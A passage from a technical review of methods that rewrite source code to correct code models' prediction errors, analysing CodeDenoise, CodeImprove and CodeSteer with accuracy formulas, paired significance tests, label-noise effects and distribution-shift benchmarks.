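where β sets the strength of the change and ε is a small constant. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and relevance weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With β = 1 and ignoring ε, the new attention weights are about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The second token now gets the most attention, but the model can still read the others. CodeSteer applies this to about a quarter of the attention heads in some of the model's later layers.

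CodeSteer raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 78.3% on the benchmark where renaming had lowered it from 76.5% to 40.2%. Rong and colleagues also tried naming the relevant parts of the code in the prompt, which changes only the input. The table gives average accuracy over four types of obfuscation on the same benchmark.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | With added prompt | With CodeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
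| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 74.9 |

The added prompt recovered most of the loss for Qwen but made DeepSeek worse. CodeSteer helped both, and because it never rewrites the program, it can't introduce a bug. These results are for obfuscated code, so they don't show whether steering would also correct errors on ordinary programs. The tool that CodeSteer uses for its analysis could process only 152 of 820 longer programs.

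### Using a model through a service

Many commercial services return only text. CodeSteer needs the model's attention weights, CodeImprove needs its inner layers, and CodeDenoise needs its label probabilities, so none would work through such a service without changes. Rathnasuriya and Yang leave this case to future work and suggest replacing confidence scores with evidence such as execution traces or agreement between outputs.

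Normalisation and renaming by a language model need no access to the target model's internals, and neither does CodeDenoise's detector. The detector checks whether the model's answer stays the same when identifiers are renamed, which would take ten extra calls for a program with ten identifiers. Those calls need little compute with CodeBERT but may be expensive with a large commercial model.

Rewriting every program with a language model takes two calls per question, one to rewrite and one to answer. If the model first answers every question and a detector then flags 20% of the programs to be rewritten and answered again, the average is 1 + 2 × 0.20, or 1.4 calls, plus the computation the detector needs. Wen and colleagues estimate that skipping restoration can cut strong models' response time by 30% to 50%.

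A detector that needs less compute might query the model on the original program and its normalised form, then flag the program if the answers differ. This also takes two calls, but the normaliser uses almost no compute. The detector would miss any error that the model makes on both versions, and none of these studies measures how many errors it would catch.

A provider can also replace or withdraw the target model. Barkhordar and Thapa could not repeat some of their March 2026 experiments in September because two Grok models were no longer available. The same renaming lowered GPT-5.2's score by over 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by less than one, so an engineer would have to retest a rewriting method whenever the model changes.

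## Which errors rewriting can correct

The condition for success in the introduction combines two requirements: some equivalent version of the program must get the correct label from the target model, and the method must choose that version without knowing the label. For the first requirement, let L(x) be the set of labels that the target model gives to the programs in E(x):

L(x) = {M(x′) : x′ ∈ E(x)}

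Rewriting can correct an error only if the correct label c is in L(x). If the model gives every equivalent version of x the same wrong label, c is not in L(x), so no search can correct the error.

An engineer can estimate how often the first requirement holds by making many versions of each labelled program that the model gets wrong, then measuring the share of programs with at least one version that the model labels correctly. That share is the upper limit for any method that chooses among those versions. Neither the CodeDenoise paper nor the CodeImprove paper reports this limit. In the perfect-detector test by Tian and colleagues, CodeDenoise corrected 40.67% of errors on defect prediction, so at least that share had a suitable renaming.

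A single rewrite rarely corrects a wrong prediction when there are many possible labels. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Rabin and Alipour, 2020) applied seven kinds of rewrite to Java methods and used code2seq, an older model, to predict each method's name from its body. When one variable was renamed in a method that the model had named wrongly, the new prediction was right 2.9% of the time, a different wrong name 49.6% of the time, and otherwise unchanged. Only about one in 18 of the changed predictions was right.

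Rabin and Alipour report that each of the seven rewrites corrected under 3% of the methods it was applied to, but those methods include ones the model had already named correctly. Among the methods the model had named wrongly, the figures in their table put the share corrected between 2.7% and 6.6%. Trying many rewritten versions of a method would raise the chance that the model names at least one correctly, but it would also produce many more wrong names to choose from.

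### Errors within reach and out of reach

The table sorts errors by their cause.

| Cause of the error | Can an equivalent rewrite correct it? |
|---|---|
| A misleading name | Yes, by renaming |
| Unusual syntax | Yes, by using a more common form |
| Code cut off by the model's length limit | Only if the rewrite shortens the program enough |
| A fault that depends on other functions | Not reliably, unless the rewrite adds their code |
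| A fact absent from the input, such as a compiler setting | Not reliably, unless the rewrite adds the fact |
| A concept the model never learned | No, the model needs more training |

This invented C function contains everything needed to label it correctly:

```c
int clear(void) {
    int safe_buf[8];
    for (int i = 0; i <= 8; i++)
        *(safe_buf + i) = 0;
    return safe_buf[0];
}
```

The array has eight elements, numbered 0 to 7, and the loop writes to a ninth. A model might label the function "clean" because `safe_buf` resembles names in clean functions, or because `*(safe_buf + i)` is a rarer way to write `safe_buf[i]`. Renaming the array to `arr` and writing `arr[i] = 0` would keep the flaw but remove both possible causes of the model's error.

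The next function is a simplified version of a real flaw in TensorFlow's code, which Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, use as an example:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The program crashes if `num_splits` is zero, but whether that can happen depends on the code that calls the function. If one project checks for zero before every call and another never does, the same function is safe in the first and vulnerable in the second. Any method given only the function's text must give both copies the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. This limit applies to the target model and to every rewriting method placed in front of it.

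A rewrite can still change the wrong label to the right one for such a function. If the model calls the second project's copy "clean" and a rewrite changes the answer to "vulnerable", that counts as a correction. The same rewrite would make the answer for the first project's copy wrong. The formal condition holds here only because there are two labels, so any change to a wrong answer makes it right.

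Errors of this kind may be very common in vulnerability detection. Risse and colleagues sampled 300 functions that three popular datasets, including Devign, label as vulnerable. Two security researchers examined each function and confirmed 151 as vulnerable. Unlike `clear`, whose flaw is visible on its own, all 151 required information from outside the function. Of the 47 confirmed functions from Devign, 22 depended on the arguments that callers pass in, 20 on other functions, and 5 on global definitions such as macros. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, the researchers could invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

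This rules out certainty, but a model can still do better than guessing from a function's text, since a division without a check is more suspicious than one with a check. It can also do better than guessing by relying on superficial clues. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it reached 63.2% accuracy on Devign, slightly more than fine-tuned CodeBERT in the CodeImprove experiments. A rewrite that corrects a model's prediction on Devign may therefore only have replaced one superficial clue with another.

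### Adding what is missing

Adding information can correct errors that an equivalent rewrite can't. *Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (2025) compares ways of supplying the code of functions called by the tested function. The options include supplying all of them, three at random, the three most similar to the tested function, or those that use certain library functions. The search for called functions goes up to three levels deep.

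Adding called functions to the input would help when a flaw depends on what another function returns. The input would need to include the callers instead for `slice_size`, which calls nothing, and for the 22 Devign functions that depend on their arguments. A small model fine-tuned only on single functions may also make poor use of the extra code.

Extra code also counts toward the model's length limit. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, while the programs in the CodeDenoise experiments ranged from 6 to 4,062 tokens, with an average of 271. If the decisive line comes after the cut-off, deleting earlier comments or shortening earlier names might bring it within the limit, but renaming without shortening won't. Some of CodeImprove's operators make a program longer, such as splitting `int b = 0;` into two statements or writing `8 - 8` for `0`, and can push its last lines past the limit.

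More context doesn't help a model that never learned the relevant concept. Risse and colleagues cite earlier tests by two of them in which leading vulnerability detectors distinguished flawed functions from their repaired versions barely better than chance. If a model treats `i <= 8` and `i < 8` alike, any rewrite that leads it to call the flawed `clear` vulnerable will also lead it to call the repaired version vulnerable, so each correction adds a new error.

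For inputs like these, a system could withhold its answer and pass the function to a person. Risse and colleagues discuss this option for functions that nobody can judge in isolation, but point out that the model would then detect very few vulnerabilities, because almost all depend on context.

### Where the information for a correction comes from

A rewriting tool computes the new program from the old one, so the new program adds no facts about what the code does. If the final labels are more accurate, the system must be using knowledge from outside the program to make better use of the existing text.

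In CodeDenoise, some of that knowledge is in the replacement model, which learned from training programs that the target model labelled correctly. Finding those programs requires knowing their correct labels. CodeImprove relies on its sub-models, whose classifiers also learned from labelled programs. Both methods therefore avoid extra labels only in the sense that nobody has to label new programs after deployment.

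CodeDenoise depends less on those labels than CodeImprove does. When an ordinary CodeBERT proposed the names, CodeDenoise still made about 70% as many corrections as it did with the specially trained replacement model. Those corrections relied on CodeBERT's general training and on the target model's own answers on renamed copies of the input, which helped to reveal its errors. Without its trained classifiers, CodeImprove's detector did little better than guessing.

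Sub-models can correct a target model trained on the same labels, possibly because classifiers attached to its earlier layers use information that the final layers have lost. Rathnasuriya and colleagues point to research in which the earlier layers of code models did better than later ones on certain tasks. If this is the explanation, though, the system could take its answer directly from those classifiers, without rewriting the input.

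A system for image models already works this way. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) presents SelfChecker, which compares a new input's internal features with those typical of each label. For each label, it uses the combination of layers that worked best on validation data. If the layers' result differs from the model's answer, SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests another label, without changing the input. Both Tian and colleagues and Rathnasuriya and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because they considered it unsuitable for code models, but its idea of using the detector's own answer would apply to CodeImprove's sub-models.

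### The change in accuracy

Whether rewriting pays off depends on five quantities:

- a is the target model's original accuracy.
- d is the share of wrong predictions that the detector flags.
- f is the share of correct predictions that it flags.
- r is the share of flagged errors that rewriting corrects.
- h is the share of flagged correct predictions that rewriting makes wrong.

Wrong predictions make up 1 − a of the inputs. The detector flags d of them, and rewriting corrects r of those. Correct predictions make up a of the inputs. The detector flags f of them, and rewriting spoils h of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

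(1 − a)dr − afh.

This is the formula from the introduction, with each rate split into a detection part and a rewriting part. When CSR counts all mispredictions, it equals dr, and MCR equals fh. With CodeImprove's published rates, the formula reproduces all six post-rewriting accuracies to within 0.1 percentage points, if we use the lower of the two mis-correction rates given for CodeBERT on Devign.

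Rewriting breaks even when the two terms are equal, and it raises accuracy when

r / h > af / ((1 − a)d).

The right-hand side is the number of flagged correct predictions per flagged error. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy and a detector flags 60% of its errors and 5% of its correct predictions, the detector flags 6 errors and 4.5 correct predictions out of 100 inputs, so r must be more than 0.75 times h. If rewriting spoils 40% of the flagged correct predictions, it has to correct more than 30% of the flagged errors.

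With the same detector and a model that is 98% accurate, the flagged inputs would include only 1.2 errors and 4.9 correct predictions. r must then be more than about 4.1 times h, which is impossible if h is 40%, because r would have to exceed 100%. A more accurate target model therefore needs a detector that raises fewer false alarms.

### Reversing the label instead

In a task with two labels, there is a simple alternative to rewriting. The system can reverse the label of every flagged input, which corrects every flagged error and spoils every flagged correct prediction. Both r and h are then 1, and the change in accuracy is

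(1 − a)d − af.

Reversal raises accuracy whenever the model is wrong on more than half of the flagged inputs. It needs only the detector, so it avoids CodeImprove's slow search.

CodeImprove's published flagging rates on Devign imply that the model misclassified between 69% and 75% of the flagged functions, so reversing its predictions on flagged functions should work well. The last column below is calculated from those rates, and Rathnasuriya and colleagues did not run this experiment.

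| Target model | Original accuracy | After rewriting | After reversing flagged labels (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.7% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| RoBERTa | 61.6% | 68.8% | 75.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.4% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

For CodeBERT, the rates imply that the detector flagged about 717 errors and 235 correct predictions among the 2,732 test functions. Reversing every flagged prediction would correct the 717 errors and introduce 235 new ones, a net gain of 482. Rewriting corrected about 286 errors and introduced about 45, a net gain of 241, half as many. It did not change the other 621 flagged predictions, about 69% of which were wrong.

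Shifting the program's internal representation, the newer method from Rathnasuriya and Yang, doesn't close the gap, at 76.75% for CodeBERT and 68.32% for GraphCodeBERT.

On defect prediction, replacing every flagged label with one of the other three at random would correct a third of the flagged errors and make all the flagged correct predictions wrong. Accuracy would rise by 0.7 to 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for CodeImprove. CodeImprove does better because it leaves most of the flagged correct predictions unchanged. It corrects 27% to 33% of the flagged errors, which is no better than random relabelling.

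When renaming `a1_selection` to `count` corrects a label, a developer can see that the original name probably caused the error. Simply reversing the label would also correct it but wouldn't show the cause, and accuracy doesn't measure this advantage of rewriting.

### Is the detector that good?

If CodeImprove's published rates are right, the benefit on Devign comes from its detector, and rewriting loses much of that benefit. The rates may instead be too high.

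Under the label-free reading described earlier, each sub-model's score in a two-label task is 3p − 1, where p is the probability it gives to the target model's label. The validity score is then 3p̄ − 1, where p̄ is the weighted average of p over the sub-models. CodeImprove flags a function when the validity score is 0.3 or lower, which means that p̄ is at most about 0.43. Reversing the target model's label on a flagged function would therefore mean choosing the label to which the sub-models give an average probability of at least about 0.57.

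So on Devign, the sub-models together favour the opposite label to the target model's for every flagged function. Reversing flagged labels is almost the same as letting the sub-models vote, with a small advantage for the target model's label. This fits the earlier suggestion that a rewrite helps by making the target model's answer match that of the sub-models.

A figure of 80.4% would then be roughly the accuracy of small classifiers attached to CodeBERT's frozen layers. That would be remarkably high, since the highest accuracy on Devign that Risse and colleagues found in their survey of leading conferences and journals was 67.61%, almost 13 points lower. CodeImprove's accuracies after rewriting for CodeBERT and RoBERTa are also above 67.61%. Because so many flaws depend on code outside the function, and some of the dataset's labels are wrong, it's hard to see where such an improvement would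 come from.

The rates could be too high because the validity score is computed using the correct label, as a literal reading of its definition would imply. They could also be too high if the researchers chose the threshold using the test set, or if the sub-models' training data included some test functions, though there is no direct evidence of either. The formula closely matches the published accuracies, but this shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, since a leak of the correct labels would affect them all together.

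A replication could settle the question with a few inexpensive checks on the released code:

1. Run the detector on the Devign test set and save the list of flagged functions. Then shuffle the file of correct labels and run it again with the same random settings. A detector that doesn't use those labels will flag exactly the same functions.
2. Train the sub-models on the training set alone, choose the threshold on the validation set, and compute d and f on the test set.
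3. Measure the accuracy of the sub-models' weighted vote and of reversing the flagged labels, alongside the accuracy after rewriting.

If the detector flags the same functions after the labels are shuffled, and reversal still reaches about 80%, the detector is as good as reported. Researchers should then present the sub-models as a better vulnerability classifier, and rewriting would have no clear purpose in two-label tasks except to help explain errors. If shuffling changes which functions are flagged, the detector has been using the correct answers.

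The flagged functions might also stay the same while d falls or f rises in the second check, which would suggest that the cause is the choice of threshold or overlap between the training and test data. Either way, the accuracy after rewriting would also have to be measured again, because the search uses the same score to choose which rewritten program to keep.

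## Measuring the gain and testing it under distribution shift

### Putting the results on one scale

Rathnasuriya and colleagues claim that CodeImprove corrects more errors than CodeDenoise. For defect prediction with CodeBERT, they compare CodeDenoise's correction rate of 20.45% with their own 32.8%. As the introduction explained, the denominators differ: the rate from Tian and colleagues covers all mispredictions, while the one from Rathnasuriya and colleagues covers only the flagged ones, here 57.9% of the total. As a share of all mispredictions, CodeImprove's rate is

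0.579 × 0.328 ≈ 0.190,

or 19.0%, so the claimed advantage disappears.

The published accuracy supports this calculation. If CodeImprove had corrected 32.8% of all errors, CodeBERT's accuracy would have risen from 81.98% to about 87.1%, after subtracting the 1.0% of correct predictions that it made wrong. Correcting 19.0% of all errors gives almost exactly the published 84.53%.

The table covers the two models that both papers tested on this dataset. The correction rates for CodeImprove and the gains for CodeDenoise are calculated from published figures.

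| Model and method | Accuracy before | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, CodeDenoise | 85.47% | 20.45% | 0.35% | 2.67 |
| CodeBERT, CodeImprove | 81.98% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 2.55 |
| GraphCodeBERT, CodeDenoise | 83.90% | 28.37% | 0.30% | 4.32 |
| GraphCodeBERT, CodeImprove | 81.91% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 1.54 |

This doesn't prove that CodeDenoise is better, because the target models differ. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 27,058 programs, while Rathnasuriya and colleagues used 21,647 and kept 5,411 for validation. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same fine-tuned model. Rathnasuriya and colleagues say they left CodeDenoise out of their experiments because its evaluation used an unpublished split of each test set. However, the 20.45% they quote comes from a separate experiment on the whole test set.

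The reported running times also cover different sets of inputs. CodeDenoise's 0.48 seconds is an average over all inputs, since its total of 35.98 hours covered about 270,000 test programs. CodeImprove's 50 to 59 seconds applies only to the inputs it adapts. On defect prediction with CodeBERT, it flags about 13% of programs, so its average over all programs is between 6 and 8 seconds. That is still more than ten times CodeDenoise's average, although the two teams used different graphics cards.

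Relative figures can be misleading in other ways. Rathnasuriya and colleagues report a "relative improvement", which divides the gain in accuracy by the gap between training and test accuracy. On vulnerability detection, CodeBERT gained 8.78 points and RoBERTa 7.25, but their relative improvements were 51.28% and 74.4%. RoBERTa's was higher because its gap was about 10 points, compared with 17 for CodeBERT. The measure therefore depends on both how much rewriting helps and how closely the model fits its training data.

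On average, CodeDenoise corrected 22.39% of errors and fine-tuning corrected 9.55%. Tian and colleagues give two figures for the relative improvement, 134% from dividing these averages and 330% from calculating the improvement for each of the 18 models and then averaging. About half of the 330% comes from two models for which fine-tuning corrected less than 1.5% of errors. The difference between the average rates is easier to interpret than either relative figure.

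### The target model's training matters too

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same three models as the CodeImprove experiments, using the same datasets and the same training, validation and test set sizes. On defect prediction, their models did about as well without rewriting as the CodeImprove models had done with it.

| Model | Earlier model | Earlier model with CodeImprove | Later model, no rewriting |
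|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 81.98% | 84.53% | 84.41% |
| RoBERTa | 80.02% | 82.91% | 82.17% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 81.91% | 83.45% | 85.40% |

Rewriting might still improve the later models, but a gain of two or three points over one fine-tuned model is no larger than the difference between two rounds of fine-tuning. Researchers should fine-tune the target model several times with different random seeds and report the gain from rewriting for each.

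The gains on Devign are harder to explain this way. The later CodeBERT scored 63.32% there, far below the 71.52% the earlier one reached with CodeImprove.

### Small samples and paired tests

CodeDenoise's largest average gain was on authorship attribution, but the comparison with fine-tuning on that task used only 66 test programs. CodeBERT classified 56 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly, so CodeDenoise's correction rate of 30% means it fixed three errors. With so few errors to correct, an exact 95% confidence interval for the correction rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

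A paired test is suited to this kind of result because it compares predictions for the same programs before and after rewriting:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 7 |

McNemar's test uses only the programs whose result changed. Let b be the number corrected and c the number spoiled. If rewriting had no overall tendency to help or harm, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For three corrections and no harm, the chance of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is

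2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

Three corrections are therefore weak evidence of a real gain. Even without introducing any new errors, CodeDenoise would have needed six corrections to bring this probability, the p-value, below the usual limit of 0.05.

Fine-tuning corrected two errors and introduced one, leaving it with 57 correct predictions to CodeDenoise's 59. The published totals don't show which programs each method got right, but a lead of two gives a p-value of at least 0.5 however much their correct predictions overlap.

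For larger numbers of changes, the test can use the approximation

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance. On defect prediction with CodeBERT, CodeDenoise's rates correspond to about 201 corrections and 20 spoiled predictions. This gives a z of about 12, so chance can't explain the gain on that test set.

Even on a large test set, a small gain can be due to chance. In the CodeImprove experiments, hill climbing raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on defect prediction from 81.91% to 82.04%. The published rates imply that it corrected about 70 predictions and made about 61 correct ones wrong, which gives a z-score of about 0.8, so the gain could easily be chance.

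McNemar's test assumes that the programs are independent, but functions from one project share names, libraries and coding style. If the test set contains many projects, researchers can account for this by resampling whole projects and recalculating the gain each time. Devign contains only FFmpeg and QEMU, so it can't show how much the gain varies between projects.

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Rathnasuriya and colleagues report a paired test. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and significance tests and publishing the raw predictions. Anyone could then use those predictions to build the table above for any pair of methods.

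### Wrong labels and duplicate programs

Even a large gain means little if the labels in the test set are wrong. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, security researchers checked 300 functions labeled vulnerable and confirmed only 151 of them. The sample came from three datasets, so the rate for Devign alone may differ. But about 45% of Devign's functions are labeled vulnerable, so if half of those labels were wrong, about 22% of all its labels would be wrong. A perfect vulnerability detector would then have a measured accuracy of at most about 78%.

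By that estimate, the 80.4% calculated earlier for reversing CodeBERT's flagged labels would be higher than a perfect detector's score. A system can beat a perfect detector on such data only by also predicting the labelling mistakes, which is possible because the training labels come from the same process and may contain the same mistakes.

Random labelling mistakes have the opposite effect and make a real gain look smaller. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-label task is wrong, regardless of what the model predicts. A true correction then counts as a correction with probability 1 − e and as harm with probability e. The measured gain is therefore

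(1 − 2e) × the true gain.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 5 points appears as a gain of 3. A researcher who suspects systematic labeling mistakes should have specialists check a sample of the programs whose predictions changed, without telling them which prediction came from the rewritten version.

Dataset descriptions can contain mistakes too. Both CodeImprove and *Beyond Confidence* describe Devign as having 14,858 vulnerable functions and 12,460 clean ones, which would make about 54% of the dataset vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues' count gives about 45%. The accuracy, precision and recall that CodeImprove reports for CodeBERT imply that about 46% of the test functions were vulnerable, so the experiment probably used the right labels and only the description is wrong.

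Duplicates can make a method look better than it is. If the same function is in both the training set and the test set, the model may have memorised its label. Rewriting can add to this problem when a test function is a copy of a training function with different names. CodeDenoise's replacement model has learned names from the training set, so it may restore the original ones and allow the target model to match the function to its memorised label. This would count as a correction but wouldn't help with new code.

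Comparing the exact text of programs misses such copies. A researcher can instead normalise every program, compute a short code called a hash from the result, and put all programs with the same hash in the same part of the data. Asgari and colleagues recommend publishing the hashes and commit identifiers, which record the project version each program came from, so that others can check for overlap. Neither the CodeDenoise paper nor the CodeImprove paper describes such a check.

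### Kinds of distribution shift

The test programs in the CodeDenoise and CodeImprove experiments resemble the training programs, so neither set of experiments shows that rewriting helps under distribution shift. The table lists five kinds of shift that may occur after a model is deployed.

| Shift | What changes | How to build a test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Newer code replaces older code | Train on code written before a date and test on later code |
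| Project | Subject matter, conventions and internal functions | Keep whole projects out of training |
| Author | Habits in naming and layout | Keep all of an author's programs out of training |
| Language version | Syntax and sometimes behaviour | Train on one version and test on another |
| Library | The functions that programs call | Keep programs that use a library, or a new release of it, out of training |

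These shifts often occur together. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a code completion dataset that tests models on unfamiliar codebases. A new codebase can differ in content, conventions and library use. *WILDS* also lists the shift between Python 2 and Python 3, and the shift from artificial training examples to real use. For instance, completion systems often perform poorly on the completions that programmers request most, such as calls to library functions.

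A change in language version can affect the rewriting tool as well as the target model. For example, `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. A rewrite that preserves behaviour in one version may therefore change it in the other, and the same program text may need a different label.

Author shift doesn't apply to the usual form of authorship attribution. The model has no correct label for a program whose author was absent from training, and rewriting the program can't add one.

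### How much accuracy falls

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for distribution shift in functionality classification, with two Python datasets and one Java dataset. For the smaller Python dataset, they collected 200,462 accepted solutions to 75 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The other two, Java250-S and Python800-S, come from the same collections as two of the datasets in the CodeDenoise experiments.

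For each kind of shift, they trained a model on one part of the data and tested it on both familiar and shifted programs:

- For author shift, they picked programmers at random and kept their solutions for the shifted test set.
- For time shift, they used the newest solutions to each problem.
- For token shift, they looked for tokens that occur mostly or only in certain programs and used these to separate the shifted programs from the rest.
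- For syntax shift, they compared the syntax trees of all solutions to a problem and selected those that differed most from the others on average.

The table shows the difference in CodeBERT's accuracy between shifted and familiar programs, in percentage points. A negative number means CodeBERT did worse on shifted programs.

| Shift | Python75 | Java250-S | Python800-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | −0.08 | +0.43 | +0.26 |
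| New programmers | +0.23 | −0.04 | +0.80 |
| Newer solutions | +1.38 | no dates | no dates |
| Unusual tokens | −1.59 | −7.65 | −7.53 |
| Unusual syntax trees | −12.48 | −8.78 | +1.58 |

Programs from new programmers and newer solutions did not hurt CodeBERT's accuracy, probably because these programs still solved the same problems. Unusual tokens and syntax had a much larger effect, though not in every dataset. In Java250-S, unusual tokens raised CodeBERT's error rate from 3.08% to 10.73%.

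Smaller models without pre-training were more sensitive to shift. On Python800-S, a simpler model, a convolutional network, lost 10.29 points on code from new programmers and 25.44 on code with unusual tokens. A rewriting method could therefore appear robust to shift only because its target model already is.

*CodeS* would be convenient for testing input adaptation. Its token-shift test set contains programs with unusual text, including unusual names, which CodeDenoise can change, and its syntax-shift set contains programs with unusual structure, which some of CodeImprove's operators can change. If rewriting works by making programs more familiar to the model, it should correct more errors on these test sets than on ordinary ones. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Rathnasuriya and colleagues ran this experiment.

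Hu and colleagues also tested the models on problems that were absent from training. Accuracy was zero because the correct labels weren't among the models' options. Rewriting such programs can't correct their labels, so they should go to a person.

Contest programs are a poor test of shift between real projects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) examines models that decide whether a code change fixes a vulnerability. When the researchers kept all changes from related repositories in the same part of the data, models given only code had F1 scores 16% to 28% lower than with random splits. Even a simple word-based model lost accuracy, which suggests that part of the original performance came from words specific to each project.

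Distribution shift is also a problem for large language models. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues divided data by organisation, project and module within a project. Each new domain was a significant challenge for CodeT5, Codex and ChatGPT, in both code summarisation and code generation.

The evidence on time shifts is less clear. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) reports that project, author and time shifts all lowered performance, but that newer versions of the same code had little effect. Splitting data by time can also exaggerate the effect of time. In the security patch data, the share of changes that fix vulnerabilities declined over time, and the researchers concluded that changes in the dataset's make-up mattered more than real changes in the code.

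A detector that catches 60% of vulnerable functions and raises false alarms on 10% of clean ones has an F1 score of about 0.70 when 45% of functions are vulnerable. If only 5% are vulnerable, the score falls to about 0.34, even though the detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. Researchers should therefore report the share of vulnerable functions in each period, along with both rates.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test of shift between languages that uses solutions to the same problems in Python, C++ and Java. Each problem is assigned to either training or evaluation in all three languages, so a predictor of correctness can't do well just because it was trained on the same problem in another language. In a second test, the predictor is trained on contest problems and evaluated on practical tasks that call libraries, and then the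 reverse.

### Detectors on unfamiliar code

Under distribution shift, a misprediction detector can fail even if the rewriting step still works. Detecting unfamiliar programs doesn't solve this, because the model may still label them correctly. CodeBERT correctly labelled 89% of the unusual-token programs in Java250-S, so rewriting all of them could turn many correct predictions into wrong ones.

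Detecting unfamiliar code is difficult as well. Hu and colleagues tested four detectors with the convolutional network. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest, distinguished unfamiliar problems from familiar ones with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.91. None of the three more elaborate detectors scored above 0.71. On solutions by new programmers, maximum softmax probability scored between 0.48 and 0.58, close to random guessing.

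Small but important changes to code are especially easy to miss. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents COOD, a detector that compares code with its comment. COOD recognised code from other domains and code paired with the wrong comment, but neither it nor the other detectors trained without unfamiliar examples could recognise code with inserted bugs.

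Adjusting the model's confidence may not help much either. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be correct on about 80 of every 100 programs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 13 measures of confidence or uncertainty on seven models, with three standard methods for improving calibration. The methods often improved calibration without making it easier to decide which predictions to trust, and some confident errors remained.

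This is because temperature scaling, as they apply it, divides every score by the same positive number, which changes the scores but not their order. If an engineer sends the least certain fifth of programs to a person, the same programs are sent before and after scaling. Such methods can make a threshold easier to interpret, but they can't move a confident error below an uncertain correct prediction.

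These experiments used ordinary test sets. Under distribution shift, a detector's threshold may flag a different share of programs than it did on familiar code. Neither the CodeDenoise paper nor the CodeImprove paper tests its detector on shifted code, so an engineer would need to measure the detector's performance on such code.

### A protocol for testing a claimed gain

An engineer who wants to know whether rewriting will help after deployment could proceed as follows:

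1. Collect dated code from several projects. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* points out that most datasets contain only one snapshot of each project, so this may require going through version histories.
2. Use earlier code to train the target model and any auxiliary models, and to choose the operators and the threshold. Then fix all of these before looking at the test results.
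3. Build one test set from later code in the training projects and another from projects that the model has never seen. Keep duplicates and related repositories out of both test sets if they are also in the training data.
4. Run the original model, the rewriting method and the alternatives below on the same programs.
5. Run tests on the original and rewritten programs, including programs whose labels did not change. Report how many rewrites fail to compile, change behaviour or can't be tested.
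6. Report the results for each test set separately, with the number of corrections, the number of spoiled predictions and a paired test. Include the average number of model calls and the average time over all inputs.

Each alternative tests a different explanation for the gain:

| Alternative | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Leave every input unchanged | Whether rewriting helps at all |
| Reverse flagged labels, or use the second most probable label | Whether the gain comes from the detector alone |
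| Take a majority vote over the same rewrites | Whether the search chooses well among them |
| Send flagged inputs to a person | Whether rewriting is worth more than a warning |
| Fine-tune with a stated number of new labels | Whether a modest labelling effort would work better |

If the system abstains, meaning it sends uncertain inputs to a person, its accuracy on the remaining inputs can't be compared directly with the accuracy of rewriting, which is measured on all inputs. In the introduction's example of 100 programs, the detector flags 12 errors and 3 correct predictions, and rewriting raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the system instead abstains on the 15 flagged programs, it gets 77 of the other 85 right, or 90.6%. If a person labels the 15 flagged programs correctly, accuracy on all 100 is 92%, but this requires 15 manual labels.

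The effort of labelling also matters for fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of each test set, which ranged from 66 labelled programs to 50,000. A contest site produces labels automatically, but a vulnerability label may need a specialist's time. Repeating fine-tuning with, for example, 100, 500 and 1,000 labels would be more useful, because it would help show how many labels fine-tuning needs to outperform rewriting. Another comparison could be based on Prom, the toolkit from Wang and colleagues, which uses labels for up to 5% of the inputs it flags. If it flagged 20,000 of 100,000 programs, it would use up to 1,000 labels.

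The shifted test set must also be large enough to show a difference. Suppose rewriting corrects the model's predictions on 4% of programs and spoils them on 2%. A paired test needs about 1,200 labelled programs to have an 80% chance of detecting this net gain at the usual 0.05 level. A test set of 100 programs would have only about six changed predictions, so the result would usually be inconclusive.

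### How an overall gain can hide a loss

Reporting results on familiar and shifted code separately is useful because a combined score can hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other. For example, if an engineer tests a rewriting method on 800 programs from familiar projects and 200 from new ones, a gain on the first group could hide a loss on the second.

| | Familiar | Shifted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
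| Programs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right before rewriting | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| Errors flagged | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 32 | 60 | 92 |
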